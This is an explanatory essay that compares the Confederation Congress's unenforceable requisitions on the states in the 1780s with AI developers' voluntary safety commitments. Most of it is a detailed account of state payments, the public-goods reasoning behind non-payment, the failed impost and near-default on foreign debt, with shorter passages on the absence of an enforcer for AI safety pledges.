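# The Articles of Confederation and voluntary AI safety commitments: what the failure of an unenforced union shows about pledges without a federal enforcer

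## What were the Articles of Confederation, and what does it mean for a safety pledge to have no enforcer?

The Articles of Confederation were the first constitution of the United States. Under them, thirteen former British colonies agreed to act together in war and diplomacy while each continued to govern itself. They took effect on 1 March 1781 and lasted until 1789, when the present Constitution replaced them. A single-chamber assembly, the Confederation Congress, handled national business, and each state had one vote in it. Congress could declare war, make treaties and borrow money, but it could not tax anyone. It relied on requisitions, which were demands that each state supply a set share of money, men or goods, to be raised by the state's own legislature. The states had a legal duty to meet these demands, but Congress had no means to force a state to comply when it fell short.

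AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also made promises that no US federal body can enforce. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and others have told governments and the public that they will handle their models safely. Both cases raise the question of what happens to a promise to accept a burden for everyone's benefit when nobody can enforce it.

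### Drafting and ratification

The Continental Congress, which ran the war against Britain, resolved on 11 June 1776 to draw up a plan of union. John Dickinson did most of the writing, according to the introduction to the National Archives' *Articles of Confederation (1777)*. He wanted a stronger central government than the final text created. According to an EBSCO encyclopedia entry, his draft left each colony in charge of its internal affairs only where these did not interfere with the Articles, whereas the version that Congress adopted on 15 November 1777 reserved to each state every power not "expressly delegated" to Congress, and the word "expressly" later caused a good deal of trouble.

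The Office of the Historian's *Articles of Confederation, 1777–1781* recounts that the delegates quarrelled over voting, taxes and western land, and that most of them thought the result a flawed compromise but better than no national government. All thirteen states had to ratify the Articles before they could take effect. Maryland refused until states with large western claims gave them up, and after Delaware signed in May 1779, Maryland alone held up the Articles for nearly two years. British raids in the Chesapeake helped to change minds. Maryland asked the French minister for naval help, and he urged it to ratify. Virginia meanwhile agreed to give up its western claims. The drafting note that the U.S. House of Representatives prints with the text adds that Maryland's legislature also feared the enemy was using the delay to spread talk of the union's collapse. Maryland's delegates signed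 on 1 March 1781.

### What the states promised

Under Article II, each state kept its "sovereignty, freedom and independence". Article III described the union as a "firm league of friendship" for common defence and general welfare, which is more the language of a treaty than of a government.

Under Article VIII, the states were to fill a common treasury in proportion to the value of their land and buildings. Their own legislatures were to levy the taxes within the time that Congress set, so Congress never dealt with taxpayers directly. Pooling the money had advantages. The political scientist Keith Dougherty (2000) points out in *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* that one national purchaser could bargain better with suppliers and keep better accounts than thirteen states each equipping an army. But the system itself gave states no incentive to contribute. Congress had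 to rely, he writes, on legal obligation and on incentives from outside the system.

Article IX required nine states to agree before Congress could go to war, make a treaty, borrow, appropriate money or settle how much money the union needed. Most other business required seven. Because the rule required nine of all thirteen states, not just of those present, an absent delegation had the same effect as a vote against. The states paid their delegates and could recall them at any time. As a result, at least nine states had already agreed to the sum by the time a demand for money reached a state legislature.

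Article XIII required every state to abide by Congress's decisions on the matters the Articles entrusted to it. It also barred any change to the text unless Congress agreed and every state legislature then confirmed it. *Articles of Confederation* (2006), from the Center for the Study of Federalism, reports that every attempt at amendment failed to meet this requirement. It adds, in partial defense of the drafters, that unanimity looked less hopeless in 1777 than it does in hindsight, because colonial communities had often reached broad agreement through long deliberation.

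### A legal duty with no means of compulsion

Congress's requisitions were legally binding on the states. Article IX called a requisition for troops "binding", and Article XIII obliged the states to comply with the others. Alexander Hamilton acknowledged in *The Federalist 15* (1787) that Congress's resolutions on men and money were in theory laws that bound the states, but wrote that in practice they were "mere recommendations".

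Before the Articles took effect, politicians had already seen that the union would have no enforcer. *Coercive Powers Amendment* (Ruppert, 2015) traces the attempts to fix this. In October 1780 the New York Assembly proposed that when a state fell behind, Congress should order the commander-in-chief to march the army into that state and make it deliver. A convention of northern states at Hartford endorsed the idea, but only for 1780 and 1781, and it reached Congress that December. James Warren of Massachusetts was appalled that soldiers might collect their own pay by force.

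A more careful version followed within days of ratification. On 6 March 1781 Congress asked James Madison, James Varnum and James Duane for a plan to put its decisions into effect. *Amendment to Give Congress Coercive Power over the States and Their Citizens* (2024), from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, reproduces what they wrote. They argued that Article XIII already gave Congress "a general and implied power" to enforce the Articles, but that a delinquent state might call any particular measure illegal because the text specified no method. Their amendment would have let Congress use force by land and sea, seize the ships and goods of a delinquent state or its citizens, and cut off its trade until it complied. Madison told Thomas Jefferson that two or three armed vessels would be enough for most states. A committee with one member from each state reduced the plan to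 a right to impose short wartime embargoes and a request that states earmark their taxes for Congress. According to Ruppert, the majority saw even this as a threat to state sovereignty, and it failed.

In *The Federalist 21* (1787), Hamilton later doubted that Congress had an implied power to coerce the states. If each state kept every power it had not "expressly delegated", Congress could hardly claim this one by inference. He thought it absurd for a government to lack such a power, but he could not honestly read the wording any other way. Although he and Madison's committee disagreed about the law, both accepted that the states had a duty to pay and that Congress had no agreed way to act when they did not.

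The states refused to give Congress the power to enforce its decisions partly because they distrusted central power. Hamilton gave another reason in *The Federalist 15*. He argued that a penalty can be imposed by a court or by an army. Courts can enforce their judgments against individuals, but enforcing one against a state takes soldiers, so in a union that commands states instead of citizens, any serious breach could lead to war. Military force was the only means of enforcement available in 1781, and few people wanted it used. By contrast, a court can fine an AI developer or order it to stop selling a product without military force. Enforcing a pledge against a company therefore avoids one of the main obstacles the Confederation Congress faced, though this is an inference from Hamilton's argument, which concerned only states.

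In *Vices of the Political System of the United States*, notes he wrote in April 1787, Madison blamed the lack of enforcement on "a mistaken confidence" in the good faith, honour and sound policy of the state legislatures. He also saw that without enforcement, if each state doubted that the others would comply, none might comply, even though all were privately willing. He added that if the union was only a league of sovereign powers, then under the ordinary doctrine of treaties a breach by one member released all the others.

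### What an AI safety pledge is

A voluntary commitment here means a company's public promise about safety that carries no legal penalty if the company breaks it. Companies have made some of these promises to governments. The White House obtained a set in 2023, and sixteen technology companies signed another at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In the Seoul commitments, the companies promised, among other things, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to keep their models within them.

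A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* (2024) observed that what the companies promised in Seoul amounted to having and following such a policy, which Anthropic calls a Responsible Scaling Policy. Around the next summit, in Paris, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all published frameworks and Google DeepMind revised its own, according to Peter Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. A company can rewrite its own framework without asking anyone, whereas a promise to a government has a fixed text, and the government may object to a change.

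An enforcer is a body outside the promisor that can find out what the promisor did, judge whether that broke the promise, and impose a penalty if it did. Each of these jobs can be done without the others, so it helps to look at them separately, both under the Articles and for AI safety pledges.

In the 1780s, Congress could easily tell whether a state had met its obligations, because it could count what the state had sent. Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether an AI developer tested a model properly before releasing it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that developers have worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, on evaluations before release. But testing is not enforcement, because an evaluator might find a danger and have no power to act on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier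 AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make CAISI's evaluation mandatory and finds that CAISI could not block a release. The developer could also go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

The Articles set out a detailed procedure for judging disputes between states. If the two sides could not agree on judges, Congress named three people from each state, and the parties took turns striking names until thirteen remained. Seven to nine of those were then drawn by lot, and any five of them could decide the case. The judgment was final, and Congress filed it among its acts, but the Articles named nobody to carry it out. A state that disputed its requisition had no comparable court. AI pledges are hard to judge because they are vaguely drafted. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, cite a *Washington Post* report that the White House pledge was broadly worded,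 with no specific deadlines or reporting requirements.

The Center for AI Safety wrote that companies could violate their policies "without serious repercussions". A reader who commented on the piece reasonably thought this too simple. A company that drops a pledge looks untrustworthy to its staff, customers and regulators. It may face claims for deceptive advertising if it used the pledge to sell a product, or for misleading its shareholders if it is publicly traded. Teams and procedures built around a promise are also hard to dismantle. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner mention, with disapproval, that an unnamed official at the Federal Trade Commission thought a broken White House pledge might count as a deceptive practice under federal consumer law. Breaking a pledge therefore has consequences, but they are uncertain, and most of them arise from misleading people rather than from building something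 dangerous.

An enforcer need not be a government. In Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), a professor of political economy suggests an independent trust, or an insurer with audit rights, as long as the company can neither fire the enforcer nor rewrite the contract alone. The industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, falls short of this. According to Lawfare, every major developer except xAI belongs to the forum, but it has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

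The main difference between the two cases is therefore whether a higher authority could compel compliance. The Articles legally bound the states, but no government above the states could force them to comply. Most safety pledges do not legally bind developers, but every developer operates under governments that could compel it by legislating. The Confederation Congress could gain the power it lacked only if all thirteen state legislatures agreed to grant it. A modern government that wants to enforce a company's pledge needs to pass a statute, which may be politically very difficult but does not require the company's consent.

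### Earlier uses of the comparison, and its limits

Several writers on AI have drawn on the 1780s, mostly to make other points. The Trustless Computing Association's *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* proposes a global convention modeled on the one in 1787, with nations in place of the American states, and credits OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a similar suggestion. Kevin Frazier, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, uses the period to argue that the federal government, rather than California or New York, should regulate the development of frontier models. The National Law Review's *Preempting Fragmentation* (2025) cites the trade quarrels of the 1780s in support of a moratorium on state AI laws. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) compares today's debate between AI safety and acceleration to Jefferson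 and Hamilton's dispute over federal power.

*The Enlightened Absolutists* comes closest to addressing pledges. It criticizes the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide its model Claude. That document covers the model's conduct, so it differs from a safety framework, but the criticism applies to both because the company writes the text, interprets it and can change it at will. The essay draws from the American founders the lesson that rules should make it against people's interest to defect, instead of relying on their good character. It does not discuss requisitions, so comparing developers to the delinquent states is a further step that needs its own evidence.

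The Confederation's failure can refute the general claim that parties will keep a solemn promise because they all gain from it and the law requires it. As a single precedent, it cannot show how likely a given company is to break its word. Hamilton's and Madison's accounts also call for some care. Hamilton was urging New Yorkers to ratify a new constitution, and Madison was preparing the case for one, so neither had much reason to dwell on what the old system did well.

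Under the Articles, the states paid a good part of what Congress asked, and scholars still disagree about why. Dougherty (2001), in *Defending the Articles of Confederation*, calls it a "fundamental mystery" that they contributed sizeable sums while supposedly caught in a collective action problem, in which all gain if all contribute but each does better by letting the others pay. Dougherty was answering the economist Russell Sobel, who denied that the states faced such a problem at all. If Sobel is right, the lack of an enforcer explains less of the Confederation's failure than Madison and Hamilton believed, and that failure is a weaker warning for AI developers.

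## How much did the states pay when Congress asked, and why did they not pay the rest?

Between October 1781 and June 1786, Congress wanted about $8.2 million from the states, and they paid about $3.5 million in answer to its requisitions. About $2.7 million of this counted as specie (gold and silver coin), the only money foreign creditors would take. The states paid more than one would expect if they paid only under compulsion, but far less than Congress needed to pay its debts.

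### How a requisition became a payment

On 2 August 1786 Congress voted to ask the states for $3,777,062. About $447,000 was for running the government, including its small army. About $1.72 million was for foreign lenders, and $1.61 million was for a year's interest to Americans who held the national debt. DocSouth, the University of North Carolina's archive of southern documents, reproduces the text of the request.

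Congress then divided the total into state quotas. Article VIII required it to base them on property values, but nobody had reliable figures. *The Distribution of Congressional Spending During the American Revolution, 1775-1780* (Grubb, 2008) compared several wartime demands with modern population estimates and found that Congress in practice went by population. Congress consistently asked somewhat too much of Massachusetts, Maryland and South Carolina for their populations, and too little of New York, Delaware and Georgia. In 1786 Virginia had the largest quota, about $646,000, and Georgia the smallest, about $40,000.

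Each state owed part of its quota in specie and could pay the rest in indents, which were certificates for unpaid interest on the national debt. Virginia, for example, owed $371,136 in specie and $274,707 in indents.

Next, the state legislature had to pass a tax. Until it did, the loan officer, Congress's financial agent in the state, was not supposed to issue indents. After that, a bondholder could take his bonds to the loan officer and receive indents for the interest owed through the end of 1785. He could use them to pay part of his own taxes, or sell them to a neighbour who owed tax. The state collected both coin and indents and sent them to Congress's Treasury, which credited them against the state's quota. Congress wanted all this done by 1 January 1787. If a state had not collected its share of indents by 1 July, it was to make up the difference in coin.

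A state got no credit for indents unless it also sent about $1.33 in specie for every dollar of them. Massachusetts had imposed a similar rule on individual taxpayers under the previous requisition. According to a notice in the Hartford Courant, they could pay a third of a March 1786 tax in indents if they added $5 in specie for every $10 of indents.

Congress had little control over what happened after it set the quotas. E. James Ferguson found in *The Power of the Purse* (1961) that even Congress's own loan officers handed indents to state authorities whether or not the legislature had met Congress's conditions.

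### What Congress asked for and what it received

The table combines Ferguson's account with a circular that the Board of Treasury, which ran the national finances, sent to the state governors about the 1786 requisition.

| Requisition | Sum asked | What Congress would accept | Sum received |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1781 | $8,000,000 | Specie, or notes issued by Congress's finance office | $1,329,009 by the end of 1783 |
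| September 1782 | $1,200,000 | Specie, which states could pay directly to holders of national bonds | No returns had reached the Treasury by 1785 |
| April 1784 | $2,670,000 | Up to a quarter in indents | Counted with the next row |
| September 1785 | $3,000,000 | Up to two-thirds in indents | $1,382,995 in specie and $741,806 in indents, on all requisitions, from January 1784 to June 1786 |
| August 1786 | $3,777,062 | $2,170,430 in specie, the rest in indents | Disputed: $663, or about $75,000 |

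Adding up the sums Congress requested would count some money twice. In 1784 Congress decided to press for only half of the $8 million it had demanded in 1781, and the $2.67 million was what the states still owed on that half. The 1785 requisition called for three-quarters of the other half, and the 1786 requisition included the remaining $1 million. Congress had also separately demanded $2 million, all of which was still unpaid in 1785, according to the Library of Congress text of that year's requisition.

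The Board's circular, which DocSouth also reproduces, put the total asked at $11,977,062 and the amount unpaid at $8,523,252, so the states had paid 29 percent. But the Board's total included the whole August 1786 requisition, while its count of payments stopped at 30 June, before Congress had voted that requisition. Without it, the total falls to about $8.2 million and the share paid rises to 42 percent. Adding the dormant $2 million to that smaller total lowers the share to 34 percent. The Board gave none of these percentages, but they follow from its figures. They show how much the states' record depends on which demands one counts.

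The $1,382,995 in specie received after 1783 includes $256,445 for supplies from South Carolina, which Robert Morris, the merchant who ran Congress's finances until 1784, had agreed to credit as if they were coin. Without those supplies, the states sent $1,126,550 over two and a half years. The Board calculated that after the costs of running the government, only $39,032 of this remained for Congress's other obligations in specie, including its foreign debts, which it could not pay. Ferguson likewise concludes that requisitions raised almost enough for the ordinary costs of federal administration.

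The records of indents are much less reliable. The Board reported receiving $741,806 of them by June 1786, but a Treasury statement that Ferguson used shows none in 1785 and only $29,901 in 1786. Ferguson calls the Treasury's records for these years obscure and contradictory. The Board may have been counting indents that states had collected in taxes, while the Treasury statement counted only those it had formally credited. In 1787 Congress stopped requiring states to send specie with their indents. The Treasury took in $370,257 of indents that year and $1,041,756 in 1788, so the requirement had evidently kept states from sending many of them earlier.

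The states differed widely in how much they paid and in what form. Virginia delivered $110,000 in specie in 1786 and was the only state to have earned credit under the indent rules by then. When the Board sent out the next requisition after 1784, it told North Carolina's governor in a letter, also in DocSouth, that $311,338 was still due on the 1784 demand. The Board believed that most states had paid nothing on the requisition of September 1782. New Jersey refused to pay the requisition of 1785. South Carolina paid largely in supplies, and Pennsylvania and New York increasingly met their obligations by paying their own citizens.

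Treasury figures also leave out some of what the states spent on the common cause during the war, such as the cost of recruiting soldiers, raising militia and maintaining fortifications. When several states began paying their own troops in the national army for 1781 and 1782, Morris refused to credit the payments against their requisitions. He wanted the money to pass through Congress, even though Congress was not paying the soldiers.

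### Did the 1786 requisition bring in only $663?

The law professor Calvin Johnson writes in *The Rise of the Righteous Anger* (2005) that Congress asked for $3.8 million in 1786 and collected only $663. *Financial History* (2015), the Museum of American Finance's magazine, gives the yield as 2 percent, which would be about $75,000, more than a hundred times Johnson's figure.

The $663 figure cannot include everything the states paid after August 1786. The Treasury received hundreds of thousands of dollars in indents the following year, and Ferguson found that, up to 1789, federal income from the states and other domestic sources never fell far below domestic spending. More likely, $663 was the specie credited to this one requisition at an early date. The legislatures needed time to pass and collect a tax, and most states were still behind on earlier requisitions, so the Treasury may well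 have applied new payments to those. This is an inference from how the system worked, since Johnson gives the two sums without a closing date and does not separate specie from indents.

Even the larger figure is a very small share of the $3.8 million Congress requested. But neither figure measures the total support Congress received in 1786 and 1787, so it is misleading to quote $663 as that total.

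### Why a state might choose not to pay

In *Marginal cost sharing and the Articles of Confederation*, Dougherty and Cain (1997) used a simple model of public goods to explain why rational states would not share costs as the Articles intended. A public good, such as a common defence, benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not pay for it. A state that withheld its quota was still protected by an army that others had funded.

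Suppose that each of the thirteen states can contribute $100, and that every $100 produces $200 in benefits, which all thirteen share equally. A contribution then returns $200 ÷ 13, or $15.38, to the state that made it. The union as a whole gains $100, but the contributor loses $84.62. The table shows the result for one state, depending on how many of the others pay.

| Other states that pay | Net result if this state pays | Net result if it does not |
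|---|---|---|
| None | –$84.62 | $0 |
| Six | $7.69 | $92.31 |
| All twelve | $100.00 | $184.62 |

Whatever the others do, the state is $84.62 better off keeping its money. If all thirteen reason this way, nobody pays and each gains nothing, although each could have gained $100 if all had paid.

Larger states would recover more if they received a larger share of the benefit. If Virginia's share matched its 17 percent of the 1786 quotas, it would get back about $34 of its $100, so it would still lose by paying. In this example, a state would have a selfish reason to pay only if it received more than half of the total benefit, and at most one state could receive that much. Dougherty's fuller model similarly predicts that usually one state or none will contribute. He was revising the work of the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that a group can be "privileged" if some members gain enough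 from a public good to provide it themselves.

Many states nevertheless paid something. Dougherty explains this by arguing that contributing also brought private benefits, which went only to the state that paid. A state gains by paying when its share of the common benefit plus its private benefit exceeds the cost. In the example, the share is $15.38 and the cost is $100, so the private benefit must be more than $84.62. Virginia, with its larger share, would need about $66.

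A nearby army could supply this kind of benefit because it protected local people and property and bought its food and horses from local farmers. By Grubb's rough estimate, Congress spent about $10 million in paper money, at face value, in New England in the first year of the war. It spent some $190 million in the middle states between May 1776 and November 1779, and almost nothing in the South. Congress asked states to contribute according to population but spent where the fighting was. Grubb suggests that this may have weakened the commitment of the southern states and, to a lesser extent, New England.

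### Testing the private benefit explanation

In *State Contributions and Private Interests*, Dougherty (2000) tested this explanation by comparing the states' contributions with how close they were to the Continental Army and how much national debt their citizens held. States whose citizens were owed more interest had more to gain from payments that serviced the debt. On both measures, states were more likely to fill their quotas when they received private benefits.

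*An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) used data on Congress's requisitions for troops, rather than money, to test two explanations from the debate over the Constitution. The Federalists, who supported the Constitution, had claimed that state politicians acted separately and contributed when the army was protecting their own state's interests. The Anti-Federalists, who opposed it, had claimed that politicians understood their duty to the union and contributed according to its needs. The Federalist explanation better matched what the states actually contributed, though with an important qualification.

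These results make it hard to believe that the states acted from duty alone. The troop data end in 1783, so they cannot directly explain why the states paid so little of the money requisitions that followed. But if a nearby army was a major reason to contribute, contributions should have fallen when the army disbanded, and *The Mystery of State Contribution* (Dougherty 2000) reports that they did. The Board's figures also show a moderate fall in specie, from about $51,000 a month between November 1781 and December 1783 to about $46,000 a month from then until June 1786, or $38,000 without South Carolina's supplies.

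### Paying only if the others paid

Edmund Randolph, the governor of Virginia, blamed the states' distrust of one another. "The probable delinquency of other States has been the pretext for non-compliance," he said. This behaviour is called conditional compliance, in which a state keeps its promise only while others keep theirs.

In the example above, a state gains by withholding its money whether or not the others pay, so it does not need to guess what they will do. Their behaviour matters only if its own payment affects theirs. Suppose all thirteen states are paying and each will stop if any other does. A state that pays gains $100, while one that defaults ends the arrangement and gets nothing from later rounds. Paying can then make sense even without a private benefit, but only while the state expects the others to continue. If it thinks they are about to stop, it expects to lose $84.62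 by paying.

Randolph's word "pretext" suggests he thought some states used their neighbours as an excuse and would not have paid anyway. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut described something closer to real conditional compliance. He said that some states had paid at first but stopped on "seeing that they were left to bear the whole burden" (quoted in Dougherty 2000, *The History of State Compliance*). Madison expressed a similar worry about mutual doubt in his notes of April 1787. All three men wanted to replace the system, so their remarks are better evidence of how its critics saw the problem than of how many states reasoned this way.

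States also had a practical reason to worry about each other's payments. If some fell short, Congress could not pay interest to every bondholder. Ferguson notes that a state sending its full quota therefore had no assurance that any of the money would come back to its own citizens.

### Was the states' record really so poor?

*In Defense of the Articles of Confederation and the Contribution Mechanism* (Sobel 1999) argues that historians have judged the states against the wrong standard. It compares their payments to Congress with other tax collections of the time. The states paid a larger share of what Congress asked for than they collected of their own taxes, and that share was also higher than the new federal government's collection rate under the Constitution.

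Dougherty replied that states could contribute substantial sums even under a badly designed system. He argued that identifying a collective action problem requires evidence that the union had too little of what it was supposed to provide. Sobel answered in 2002 with a model of the best collection rate under the Articles. He accepted that the system was imperfect but maintained that state contributions were better than direct federal taxation. *The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation?*, a later article in the same spirit, treats Congress's difficulty in raising money as an advantage because it kept the central government in check.

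Sobel's comparison is a useful corrective to stories like the one about $663, because it is unfair to expect a state to hand over its full quota when it could not collect all of its own taxes. But a collection rate also depends on how much a government asks for. Ferguson thought that Morris had demanded as much as $8 million in 1781 partly to give Congress more dignity. Had Morris asked for $4 million and received the same payments, the collection rate would have doubled without giving Congress another dollar. Dougherty's question about what the union could provide is therefore more relevant, and the $39,032 left after running costs suggests that it could provide very little, at least for foreign debt. Whether a poorer central government was a good thing is a political judgement that collection rates cannot settle.

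### Could the states have paid more?

Even before the war ended, the states complained that they could not pay. Morris answered one such complaint from Rhode Island's assembly in January 1782, according to the contents list of his letters at Project Gutenberg. Gold and silver coin was certainly scarce. The country mined no precious metals, and coins that came in through trade soon went abroad again to pay for imports.

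Taxes were also heavy. Ferguson found that Massachusetts raised more than $4.3 million between 1780 and 1786 in a mixture of specie, certificates and old paper money. By 1786 its taxpayers were $931,000 behind, and later that year farmers in the west of the state took up arms in Shays' Rebellion. By then seven states had started issuing paper money. This made it harder for them to send specie to Congress, because a state had to accept its own paper for taxes if it wanted people to trust it.

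But states did collect some specie and chose to spend it elsewhere. Virginia reported receipts of $4.66 million after the war, of which $1.29 million was specie. Between July 1782 and October 1786, Massachusetts paid $884,500 in specie as interest on its own state debt, almost three times the specie Congress asked of it in 1786. Massachusetts was short of money, but it also put its own creditors ahead of the union's.

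Dougherty argues in *The History of State Compliance* that after the war the states were better able to raise money but less willing to pass it on to Congress. *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (Cain and Dougherty 1999), a study of how Congress responded to the Massachusetts rising, found that the states had enough resources to fund a national army. This is good evidence against a general inability to pay, although equipping an army was easier than meeting the 1786 requisition, most of which had to be paid in coin.

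The Board of Treasury thought badly designed taxes were part of the trouble. In its 1786 circular, it complained that states mixed taxes for Congress with taxes for their own use and depended too much on direct taxes, whose yield varied with the honesty and energy of local collectors. It also complained that states let taxpayers use a higher proportion of indents than Congress allowed, so that any shortfall came out of the specie. A state with these laws could fail to meet its quota without deciding to refuse. Samuel Osgood, a member of the Board, blamed both incapacity and self-interest, calling the state governments "weak & Selfish enough" in a November 1786 letter to John Adams.

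### Paying their own citizens instead

Some of the money that never reached Congress still went towards the national debt. In 1782 Congress stopped paying interest on the bonds it had sold to Americans during the war. Pennsylvanians held more than a third of this debt, and early the next year their legislature gave bondholders state certificates for the interest they were owed. It also levied a tax of £225,000, half payable in those certificates and half in hard money. Pennsylvania then counted the certificates towards its requisition, as Financial History explains, although Congress received no cash.

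Congress designed the indent system partly to regain control over such payments, which is why it required specie alongside the indents. Some states got around the system by acquiring national debt themselves. In 1786 Pennsylvania took in about $5.2 million of national bonds from its citizens and gave them state bonds in exchange. New York did much the same and acquired more than $2.3 million. The interest on these holdings entitled each state to enough credit to cover its quota of indents. By 1786 New York, Pennsylvania and Maryland had together taken over nearly $9 million, almost a third of the principal of the domestic debt.

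Ferguson thinks Pennsylvania had fulfilled its obligation to the union and was not simply delinquent, because it was paying a national debt to the people who were owed it. He thinks the states could have retired most of the debt in this way. This alarmed politicians who wanted a stronger Congress, since the debt was their best argument for giving Congress the power to tax.

These payments also fit Dougherty's explanation well. If a state spent $100 on interest to its own bondholders, nearly all of it stayed with its citizens, many of whom could vote, so the private benefit could easily exceed the $84.62 needed in the example. If it sent $100 in specie to Congress for the French loan, it received only its share of the general benefit of good credit abroad, and the private benefit was close to nothing. Foreign lenders could not vote for state legislators or use indents to pay Pennsylvania taxes.

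## How close did the United States come to default by 1786, and why could Congress not get a tax of its own?

By the end of 1786 the United States had already defaulted on its debt to France. It still paid its Dutch lenders on time, but relied heavily on new Dutch loans to do so. Congress had twice asked the states to let it levy an impost, a duty on imported goods, which would have brought in coin without further votes by the thirteen legislatures. Most states agreed both times, but Rhode Island and Virginia stopped the first attempt. New York's conditions stopped the second, although Pennsylvania had also attached a condition that nobody could meet.

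### What Congress owed and what it paid

France was the largest foreign creditor. Ferguson lists 18 million livres that the French government lent up to 1782, 6 million more in 1783, and 10 million that Congress borrowed in Holland with a French guarantee. At the exchange rate he uses, the total is about $6.3 million. Dutch investors had lent another $2.8 million through bankers in Amsterdam, in loans opened in 1782 and 1784, and Spain had lent a much smaller sum. Americans held far more of the debt than all foreign lenders combined. Ferguson estimates that $9 million was almost a third of the American-held debt, which implies a total of roughly $27 million.

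In February 1786 a committee of Congress listed the interest the country had to pay foreign creditors by mid-1787. University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 1* reprints the committee's report. The table compares the committee's figures with what Congress did. The figure for interest owed to American bondholders comes from the requisition of August 1786.

| Creditor | Interest needed | What Congress did |
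|---|---|---|
| French government | $240,741 by January 1787 | Stopped paying after 1785 |
| Foreign officers who had served in the war | $22,370 by January 1787 | Left them in arrears |
| Spain | $48,597 by March 1787 | Paid nothing |
| Dutch investors | $265,600 by June 1787 | Paid |
| American bondholders | About $1.61 million a year | Stopped paying in 1782, after which the states issued paper for the interest |

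The foreign items add up to $577,307. Over the previous fourteen months the states had sent money at a rate of $371,052 a year, which the committee thought too little even to run the government in peacetime. The foreign payments would grow in 1787, when the first repayments of principal to France fell due. The committee expected the French and Dutch loans to require another $1.25 million that year, and then nearly $1 million a year until 1797.

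Congress used a series of stopgaps to keep paying interest on its Dutch loans. Until early 1785 it could draw on the proceeds of the loans, but it had apparently used them up by the end of that year. In March 1786 the Board of Treasury warned John Adams, the American minister in London, that it might not be able to send enough for the interest due on 1 June. The Board asked him to leave untouched $80,000 that Congress had set aside for treaties with the Barbary powers of North Africa, so that the bankers could use it to pay the interest if the Board's money came late (*To John Adams from the Board of Treasury, 7 March 1786*, Massachusetts Historical Society).

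That year Congress also paid American merchants, in a mixture of coin and paper money, to deliver $75,000 in Holland to service its debt. Tailby (1967), in *Foreign Interest Remittances by the United States, 1785–1787: A Story of Malfeasance*, found that the results cast doubt on leaving such payments to private businessmen. New Dutch loans of a million guilders each in 1787 and 1788 then covered the interest until the new federal government took over.

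### Default or near-default?

Congress came close to missing a payment on its Dutch debt, although Ferguson reports that it had been told a single missed payment would ruin its credit with Dutch investors. He describes Congress as "already in complete default on the French loans" in 1786, the year before it missed the first repayments of principal.

Interest on the 18 million livres began in 1784 on a natural reading of the contract, but Congress read it as beginning in 1787. If Congress was right, it owed France less in 1786 than Ferguson's totals imply. But interest on the guaranteed loan had been due since November 1782, and Congress stopped paying that as well.

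Congress favored its Dutch creditors over France and Spain. The Dutch might lend again, and some Americans feared they might seize American ships if Congress failed to pay. France was insolvent and unlikely to lend more, and Spain did not press its claim. Congress treated its creditors much as the states treated Congress, paying where it expected something in return. This comparison is an inference from Ferguson's account, but legal duty does not easily explain the pattern of payments, since Congress had promised to pay all of these lenders.

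Jefferson wanted another Dutch loan to pay French officers who were still owed money, whom he called "needy and noisy creditors" (*Papers of John Adams, volume 18*). According to Veru (2021), in *The French bonds*, Congress's Dutch bankers, the Van Staphorst brothers, made an offer in 1786 that set off a bidding war for the American debt that France held. The bankers eventually persuaded the French government that it did not need to sell at a discount.

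Ferguson believed that sales of Congress's vast western lands could in time have absorbed all its debts. But surveyors worked slowly, partly because of conflict with Native Americans, and land sales had brought in only $760,000 by the end of 1788. Under the plan of 1785, buyers could also pay in American bonds. Those payments reduced the domestic debt but gave Congress no coin to send to creditors in Paris or Amsterdam.

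### The plan to compel the states

Congress first considered forcing the states to pay what they already owed. In March 1781, Madison, Varnum and Duane drafted an amendment that would have let it use soldiers and warships to do so. In the text printed by the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC), the amendment was to take effect only when every state not occupied by the enemy had enacted it, so any of those states that expected to fall behind could block it.

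Madison wanted the power because the burden of the war was falling unevenly. In a letter to Jefferson that Ruppert quotes, he complained of the "shameful deficiency" of some of the states most able to pay. Meanwhile, the army was taking food, wagons and horses from states the war had already exhausted, and leaving promissory notes in exchange. Ruppert thinks anger at these seizures also turned states against the amendment, which would have sent soldiers to collect still more.

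The weaker plan that followed in July would have let Congress impose embargoes of up to sixty days in wartime. Each embargo had to cover every state, so Congress could not have aimed one at a single defaulter. CSAC's *Committee Report on Carrying the Confederation into Effect* (2024) recounts that Congress referred this plan to another committee. That committee included Edmund Randolph and Oliver Ellsworth, who both later blamed the states' poor record partly on mutual distrust.

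In a July 1782 essay that Ruppert quotes, Hamilton warned that force would usually set groups of states against each other. A tax collected at the ports avoided this danger because its burden fell on merchants and their customers.

### The impost of 1781

Congress asked for a tax of its own on 3 February 1781, a few weeks before the Articles took effect. John Witherspoon of New Jersey had first moved that Congress should supervise the states' trade laws and have the sole right to tax imports. Congress rejected this and asked the states only for the power to levy a 5 percent duty on the value of imported goods.

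Rhode Island would not agree to the duty. Its delegate David Howell complained that the state was expected to give up the advantage of its trading position while other states kept their claims to western land. He and his colleague Jonathan Arnold also warned that the duty would become permanent, that Congress would spend more as its income grew, and that other federal taxes would follow. They called the result a "Yoke of Tyranny". In late November 1782, Paine wrote to a Providence newspaper, in *Six Letters to Rhode Island*, that the other states had all agreed, and he argued for the duty in its columns. By then the Rhode Island legislature had unanimously rejected it.

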